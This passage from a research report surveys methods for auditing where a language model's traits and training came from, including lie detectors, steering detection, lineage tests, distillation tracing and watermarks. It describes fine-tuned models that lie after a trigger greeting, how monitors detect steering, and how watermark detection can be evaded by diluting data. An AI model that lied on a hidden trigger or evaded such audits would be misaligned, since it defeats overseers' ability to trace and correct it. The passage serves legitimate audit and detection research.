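SFT and RL still differed in which weights they changed. A weight matrix has a few dominant directions that account for most of its effect. SFT tended to change the weights that contribute most to these directions, while RL mostly avoided those weights. In one layer, five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. Any two runs shared 55% to 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

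RL's changes are also smaller and more concentrated. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as RL did. They then kept only the largest single direction of each matrix's RL update, rescaled it to the size of the full update, and recovered about 99% of the RL-trained models' reasoning performance. This did not hold for SFT updates. Mukherjee and colleagues report that RL updates have nearly full rank, which is compatible with this result because an update can extend slightly in every direction while one direction produces most of its effect.

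An investigator with an earlier checkpoint could therefore look for signs of RL in the weights. But these signs may depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse updates mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway, and they saw the same pattern after SFT on a model's own selected answers. SFT on such answers could therefore look like RL. In *RL's Razor*, it also caused as little forgetting as RL.

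These measurements also describe how a model was trained without identifying any trait it learned. A trait learned through RL might be easy to isolate because the updates are concentrated, or hard to read because they are small. No study found so far has run a blind audit on models that learned the same trait at equal strength, some through SFT and others through RL.

### Prompted traits and lie detectors

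Anyone who can read the prompt used to induce a trait can usually identify the trait. An investigator who has only the model's answers has a harder task. Most research on this task concerns dishonesty, because a researcher can easily instruct a model to lie and check its answers.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that needs no access to activations. After a suspected lie, it asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple classifier uses the answers to judge whether the model lied. The researchers trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 following instructions to lie about facts, but it also detected lies by models fine-tuned to lie and by models with other reasons to say something false, such as making a sale. Prompted and trained dishonesty evidently had similar effects on how those models answered later questions. The models are now old, and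 newer ones may behave differently.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies and honest answers, includes both prompted and fine-tuned dishonesty from four open-weight models. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception and sabotage, uses four of the benchmark's seven settings. In one, the system prompt tells the model either to be honest or to deceive the user about whether a statement is true. In another, fine-tuning has taught the model to give wrong answers about a passage whenever the prompt begins with a certain kind of phrase, such as a formal greeting.

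Comparing a detector's scores on these two settings would not isolate the effect of the induction method, because the questions differ and the fine-tuned models lie only after a formal greeting. An investigator who never used one would see only honest answers. A clean comparison would prompt the original model to follow the same rule about greetings.

Lie detectors also have a narrower purpose than blind audits. They test for lying, which excludes a preference for owls and false statements that the model represents as true. Slocum and colleagues' probes suggested that models represent many beliefs implanted with documents as true. A lie detector can show that a model is being dishonest without showing why, or what else the model might do.

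### Can a model or an outside monitor detect steering?

A steered trait has no prompt for an investigator to read, so one proposal is to ask the model itself. In experiments first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows why a simple "yes" is poor evidence that a model has detected an added vector. Adding a vector to Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say that it had detected one, but raised the probability of "yes" by as much for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The vector had made the model more inclined to agree with anything. Lindsey's experiments included Claude Opus 4, which is much larger and may not have this problem.

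A better test also checks whether the model can identify the concept the vector represents. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scores detection and identification separately in a Qwen model and a Llama model, and concludes that detecting an intervention does not depend on recognising its content. An auditor relying on such detection could learn that a model had been altered without learning which trait was involved. The researchers calculated detection rates only from coherent answers, and strong steering often produced incoherent ones. An outside observer might notice the garbled text before the model's own report.

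Training can make detection far more reliable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report added steering vectors. At best, they detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms. Detection of new types of vector depended on how closely they resembled those used in training, so an unusual vector could go undetected. The training also made the models easier to steer on a test of factual questions, and in one result, compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 percentage points even without steering. An outsider auditing a commercial model could not use this method, because it requires fine-tuning the model first.

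An outside monitor with access to the activations has a simpler option. Suppose that the monitor runs the same text through the deployed system and through the saved weights without steering. At the first layer where the system adds a vector, the difference is

(h + αv) − h = αv

If the system adds the vector at every token, this difference is the same throughout the text, apart from rounding. Fine-tuning or a hidden prompt generally produces a difference that varies from token to token. One comparison could therefore reveal the steering and recover the vector, which the monitor could then translate into words. This follows from the definition of steering, but it assumes that the developer lets the monitor read activations from the live system, and companies rarely give outsiders that access.

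### What an investigator needs for each method

The most useful access depends on where the trait is stored. If the trait was induced by prompting or steering, the investigator needs to examine the deployed system, because the weights don't contain the trait. If it was induced by SFT, the most useful thing to have besides the model is an earlier checkpoint. Szablewski and colleagues also found that their tools generally worked better with a predecessor for comparison.

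The investigator may not need the weights of either version to make such a comparison. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe systematic differences between two models' answers. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually gave more abstract descriptions. It can only describe behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out, so it would probably miss a trait that appears after a rare trigger. Detecting a trait from the training data alone is even harder, since the gradient tests on number lists found at most a faint signal.

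In the table, "running system" means the ability to send inputs and read outputs, unless an entry mentions activations. The entries for steering and RL are partly inferred, because no one has run blind audits of all four methods.

| Method | Prompt | Running system | Saved weights | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually reveals the trait | Shows the behaviour; questions can detect some lies | No trace | Not needed; compare the model with and without its prompt |
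| Steering | No trace | Shows the behaviour; activations can reveal the vector when compared with the unsteered model | No trace, unless the developer has built the vector in | Not needed; the unsteered model serves instead |
| SFT on demonstrations | No trace | Chat finds some traits; bulk prompting helps with some | Tools that read activations add little | Often reveals the subject if the training was narrow |
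| SFT on synthetic documents | No trace | Continuing raw text is very effective, if the system allows it | Tools that read activations help in some cases | Often reveals the subject if the training was narrow |
| RL | No trace, though the training prompts may matter | Shows the behaviour if the investigator finds the right situation | No blind test at equal strength | Can suggest that RL took place; not shown to reveal the trait |

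## What this means for provenance audits

A provenance audit tries to establish which models, data and training steps produced a given model. An auditor examining model B may want to know whether someone built it from model A's weights, whether someone trained it on A's outputs, or where one of its traits came from. Each question needs its own evidence, because a company could build B from one model's weights and train it on a second model's answers, and B could end up with a preference that neither model normally shows.

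### Did B start from A's weights?

An auditor who has both models' weights can usually tell whether the models started from independent random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that relies on the hidden units inside each layer, each of which computes one intermediate number. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the layer's output, so a unit's position is set by chance in the random starting weights, and ordinary training doesn't change it.

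The test compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other and finds the one-to-one matching that makes the pairs most similar. It then checks whether the matched units sit in the same positions. With four units, two unrelated models would match perfectly in order about one time in 24. The smaller Llama models have about 11,000 units in each of 32 layers, so a perfect match by chance is practically impossible. For each layer, the test computes a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were unrelated. It then combines the p-values across layers.

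Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰, even when one model had trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. The test found no link between two OLMo models that had trained on the same data from different starting weights.

Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units. A second version of the test handles this by matching the units twice, each time using a different quantity that the units compute, and checking whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. This version also works on models of different shapes, and it located the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in Llama 3.2 3B. It no longer guarantees exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed as p-values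 should be.

A positive result shows common ancestry, but not which model came first. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 also test positive, even though neither derives from the other. Among newer methods, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to identify which model is the parent and which is the child, and *modelDNA* (2026) aims to identify the components of merged models.

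If B is available only through a commercial interface, the auditor has to compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give A and B the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They also compare B in this way with control models that are not its ancestors. The test identifies A as the parent only if A agrees with B significantly more often than every control does.

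Suppose B agrees with A on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. With 300 prompts, a gap this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the result would be inconclusive. With 3,000 prompts, it would occur by chance less than 0.01% of the time. Even then, the gap shows only that A and B are unusually similar, and similar training data could be the reason.

On more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents, and 90% to 95% of its claims about parentage were correct. For models below a billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 raised the share of parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of correct claims from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities. The choice of controls mattered more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the claims about these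 small models were correct.

Outputs can also make related models look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions did. *Stemma* (2026) warns that similarity between outputs may shift with the prompt or the deployment, so a hidden system prompt could affect a lineage test as well as a trait.

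An auditor who knows for certain whether B's weights came from A's still knows little about whether B has a trait from A. B may have lost a preference that it inherited from A, and it could not have inherited through its weights a preference that A showed only under a prompt or steering vector. If B learned from A's outputs but started from different weights, Zhu and colleagues' test will correctly classify the two models as independent.

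### Did B learn from A's outputs?

Tracing a student's teacher is harder because the evidence is a faint resemblance in style or probabilities. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) used grammatical patterns, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, to choose among five possible teachers. The method scored well above the 20% expected from guessing but still made many errors.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, obtained much better results by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint. They have each candidate teacher answer a set of public prompts, then measure how well the student and the checkpoint predict those answers:

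score = checkpoint's average loss per token − student's average loss per token

The teacher with the highest score is the best candidate. Suppose the checkpoint, before training, has a loss of 1.05 on teacher X's answers and 1.8 on teacher Y's, and the student's losses after training are 1.0 and 1.4. Training lowered the loss by only 0.05 for X and by 0.4 for Y, so Y is more likely to be the teacher. The student's loss is still lower on X's answers, but that may be because X writes more predictable text.

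This method ranked the right teacher first among four candidates for all 19 students with known teachers. Comparing raw losses without the checkpoint failed for every student of two of the three teachers. In one experiment, training on 32 answers was enough to identify the teacher.

The method did much worse under conditions that a real audit might face. When the teacher had written its answers under highly customised instructions unknown to the auditor, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Showing the candidates examples of the student's answers, so that they would imitate its style, raised accuracy to 75%. For public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell to zero when the auditors had only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning. This is a serious obstacle with commercial models, whose developers often hide or summarise the reasoning.

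In a real audit, the true teacher may also be missing from the list of candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore required the leading candidate to win by a minimum margin on two sets of prompts. When they calibrated the margin on other students of the same teachers, they identified the true teacher in 13 of the 19 cases and made no false accusations after removing it from the list. When they calibrated the margin without that teacher, they made false accusations in 5 of 19 cases.

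The earlier checkpoint must also predate the distillation, and the auditor may not have it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in the answers of the student and each candidate teacher, then measures the distance between the student's counts and each candidate's. To correct for candidates that resemble all the others, it subtracts the candidate's average distance to the other candidates and divides by the spread of those distances. An unusually low result suggests that the candidate is the teacher.

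Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other developers had built from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had gone through further RL or self-play without any new answers from R1. Their method chose R1 from ten candidates for all 12 models, using either mathematics or conversation prompts. When they gave Rawat and colleagues' method the already distilled parent as its checkpoint, it identified R1 for only three of the 12 on mathematics prompts.

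A teacher's stylistic trace can therefore survive RL. But Jang and colleagues also found that later SFT could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tested, and that accuracy fell sharply when several candidates were closely related. They warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that nobody used it.

### Watermarks and planted signals

A company that expects others to copy its model can put a detectable mark in the model's outputs. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark for new Claude models. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally chooses among them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. According to Anthropic, the watermark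 also covers text obtained through its API and through cloud partners.

The watermark shows that Claude was probably involved in writing a text. It does not identify the user, and it is weak in short passages and in code, where Claude has fewer free choices. To prove distillation, an auditor has to find the watermark's effect in text that a student model later writes by itself.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for this effect with the help of a small separate model, the probe. They calculate how the probe's weights would have to change to make the student's answers more probable. They calculate the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, after removing directions that unrelated models share. If the student learned from text with the real key, its direction should resemble the real key's more than the decoys'. The p-value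 follows from the ranking:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

If the real key ranks first, p is 0.001, meaning an unrelated student would produce that result about once in 1,000 audits. At this threshold, Chang and colleagues detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark used the shortest context they tested, and 45% when it used the longest. An earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

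A company could avoid detection by mixing watermarked answers with other training data. With the longest context, the method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers were watermarked, even at a looser threshold. It also worked best when tested on the same subject as the distillation. When students had been trained to copy mathematical reasoning, it detected almost nothing in their conversations or code.

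At a 1% false-positive rate, later RL training hardly affected detection of the watermark. Later SFT on clean data cut the share of students in which it was detected from almost all to between 1% and 16%, depending on the data and the length of the watermark's context. This fits the evidence that RL disturbs earlier abilities less than SFT does. The watermark's effect was still in the weights after SFT, and a different test detected it in at least 82% of those students, but that test needs the student's weights and the original training text.

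*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) goes further and chooses the teacher's words for their expected effect on a student. A stronger signal is easier to detect later but lowers the quality of the teacher's text. Neither kind of signal depends on the teacher's traits. A watermark could identify the teacher equally well whether it loved owls because of a prompt, SFT or RL, but it could not show which of these caused the preference.

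### The distillation accusations of 2026

The quality of this evidence has become a diplomatic issue. In July 2026, US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of intellectual property theft over its Kimi K3 model. Researchers replied that the officials had produced no evidence of distillation, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a more detailed advisory, which accused six Chinese companies, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

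*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that US agencies accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described developers routing requests through several channels and sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, in violation of the American companies' terms.

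China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry said that they had no legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

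The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Whether developers broke the terms of use depends on accounts and contracts, and an American company could answer much of that question from its own logs. Those logs record who requested the answers, but not which model, if any, later trained on them. Teacher tracing could provide that information, but it cannot show who collected the answers or whether they had permission. For example, someone can train on R1's answers by downloading a public dataset, without ever sending R1 a request.

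Indirect distillation can also mislead an audit. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, applied their method to models of uncertain origin. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 was one of the best matches for DeepSeek-R1. They present these results as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. If R1 had learned from o1 and QwQ from R1, QwQ could resemble o1 even if Alibaba had never used o1.

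Watermarks cannot settle the older allegations, because Claude answers collected in 2024 or 2025 do not carry the watermark Anthropic announced in August 2026. For later models, a watermark test with a known false-positive rate would be stronger evidence than a resemblance in style. In a survey of 100 innocent models, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about five, while one with a 0.1% rate would usually flag none.

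### Where did the trait come from?

A trait that two models share is much weaker evidence than a watermark, because models can acquire the same trait in many ways. Suppose 60% of students of an owl-loving teacher come to prefer owls, and so do 15% of other models. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that B learned from that teacher, finding that B loves owls should raise the estimate to only about 17%. A rarer trait would be stronger evidence, but only if the auditor had checked how rare it was. Date confusion, for example, seemed peculiar to Google's models until a reader found nearly as much of it in Qwen.

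The absence of a trait is also weak evidence. Some preferences do not transfer under ordinary training settings, and later training may suppress others. An auditor who used censorship to identify DeepSeek-R1's students might have missed the largely uncensored Llama model that Casademunt and colleagues left out of their tests.

An auditor who knows which model was the teacher can still misattribute a sentence. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original student give to a sentence the distilled model writes. If the teacher's probability is much higher, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher. But these probabilities depend on the prompt, so an auditor who runs the teacher without the prompt it had during distillation could wrongly conclude that the sentence did not come from the teacher.

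### A worked audit

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model, A, on 20,000 everyday answers from a second model, T, and releases the result as B. A hidden system prompt told T to think highly of an airline. The company deleted every answer that mentioned the airline, but B recommends that airline far more often than A does. This scenario is plausible because attitudes in *Phantom Transfer* passed between model families after similar filtering.

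The auditor first has to notice the preference, and AuditBench showed that this can be difficult. The weight test would then link B to A with near certainty. If T belongs to another family, the test would correctly find that B and T are independent, but this would give no information about the answers. Since A does not favour the airline, the auditor could conclude that the preference arose during fine-tuning.

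Teacher tracing might identify T, though an unusual system prompt could make it less reliable. If a commercial provider ran T with a watermark, the auditor could ask the provider to test B. Either test could establish that B had learned from T. The auditor would then ask T about airlines and find no preference, because the hidden prompt is gone. The auditor could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the preference came from something else in the company's data.

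The company's records could support this mistake even if every entry were true. They might list A, T, the number of answers and the filter for the airline's name, but not the prompt. A reader would see a reputable teacher, harmless questions and a sensible filter. The company might not know about the prompt if it had bought the answers from a reseller.

The training answers might reveal more, but not reliably. Hadley and Gultepe's data tests gave no usable signal for prompted teachers. A prompt search such as SALVE might recover a description of the prompt, but it requires T's weights, and researchers have tested it on number lists and preference data, not everyday answers. In the most convincing test, T would answer the same questions again with and without the suspected prompt, and the auditor would train several fresh copies of A on each set of answers, because training runs vary. This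 resembles Google DeepMind's answer-swapping experiments. If only the copies trained on the prompted answers favoured the airline, the prompt would be the cause.

Suppose instead that a steering vector gave T its preference. The weight tests would give the same results, and T would again show no sign of the preference when the auditor questioned it. Even a complete list of the company's system prompts would not include the cause. Commercial interfaces rarely let customers change activations, so the company would probably have run an open model itself. The answers would then carry no watermark unless the company had added one. With the answers and T's weights, the auditor could try Morgulis and Hewitt's method for recovering a vector, which worked on number lists but has not been tested on ordinary conversation. No study found so far has tested whether strong steering disguises a teacher's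 style.

If the company had instead fine-tuned T to like the airline, the saved weights would contain the preference. An auditor who obtained that version could question it, or compare it with the public version to see what had changed. An auditor who had only the public version would not find the preference. The weight test would show that the two versions are related but not how they differ, and teacher tracing might not distinguish them. A record that named only "T" would not identify which version was used.

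RL would also leave the preference in T's weights, but the cause of the preference could be harder to find. For example, a developer might have rewarded T for completed bookings, and this airline's flights happened to be the easiest to book. No prompt, training document or instruction to the grader would mention a preference for the airline. The auditor would need T's scored answers to check whether those that recommended the airline earned more reward, much as OpenAI's investigators did with goblins.

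| Source of T's preference | Does T's exact checkpoint show it? | Record that would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | The full prompt for each batch of answers |
| Steering vector | No, unless someone built the vector into the weights | The vector, its strength, and the layers and tokens where it was added |
| SFT | Yes | The training texts and the checkpoint before SFT |
| RL | Yes | The tasks, the reward and a sample of scored answers |

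### The records an audit needs

The failures in this example suggest that developers should keep a checkpoint from before and after each stage of training, each with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Without the right checkpoint, an auditor cannot tell which stage introduced a trait, and Rawat and colleagues' method can fail to identify the teacher model.

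An audit should record each teacher's exact version and every system prompt, activation vector and sampling setting used to generate its data. It should also cover models that only selected or scored the data, since they can pass on traits too.

The record should also include any prompts and vectors used while the student trains. An auditor who knows the wording of an inoculation prompt can test directly whether that prompt brings back the unwanted trait.

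For RL, the record should include the reward code or the grader's instructions, the grader's version, and samples of answers with their scores. The training conversations alone are not enough, as Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment with two rewards showed.

Developers should keep their filters and the data those filters rejected. A later auditor could then see what the filters were meant to catch and apply a better one, as Feng and colleagues did for *Phantom Transfer*.

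Most of these records are small. A system prompt takes a few kilobytes, and an activation vector for one layer contains a few thousand numbers. Checkpoints and RL answers take much more space, so a developer might keep only the main checkpoints and a random sample of answers. The sample would probably be enough to study a common habit but could miss a rare one.

### Current rules and standards

EU law requires some of this information, but mainly from the developers of general-purpose models. A company that modifies such a model can also take on a developer's duties, but only for its modification. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that set an indicative threshold for this at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

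The airline example would fall far below that threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1/500,000 of the threshold. The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to whether a modification can introduce a trait.

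Developers who do have these duties must document their training methods and the origin of their data. The documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a question about the models and methods used to generate synthetic data. A developer could include the system prompts and vectors in the answer, or give only the teacher's name and a general description of the process.

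A separate duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on August 2, 2026. Anthropic cited it as the reason for its watermark, and about 190 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice. The duty is meant to help people recognise AI-generated text. Watermarks can also provide useful evidence of distillation, but only to companies that hold the key or can persuade its owner to run the test.

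Voluntary standards cover other parts of the record. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tools let a developer sign the hashes of a model's files, so that a user can verify who signed them and whether anyone has altered them. This would help an auditor confirm which version of T the company had used. But a signature remains valid even if the developer leaves out the system prompt, and it cannot prove that a signed description of the training is true.

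A bill of materials lists a product's components. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a model's datasets and the models it came from. To explain the airline preference, the company would have to list the system prompt or vector as a component too, and link it to the answers T generated with it. Whoever runs the teacher is best placed to record this when generating the data. If the prompt is a trade secret, they could publish only its hash and show the text to an auditor later. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had changed the prompt since, but would need the generation logs to confirm that T had used it.
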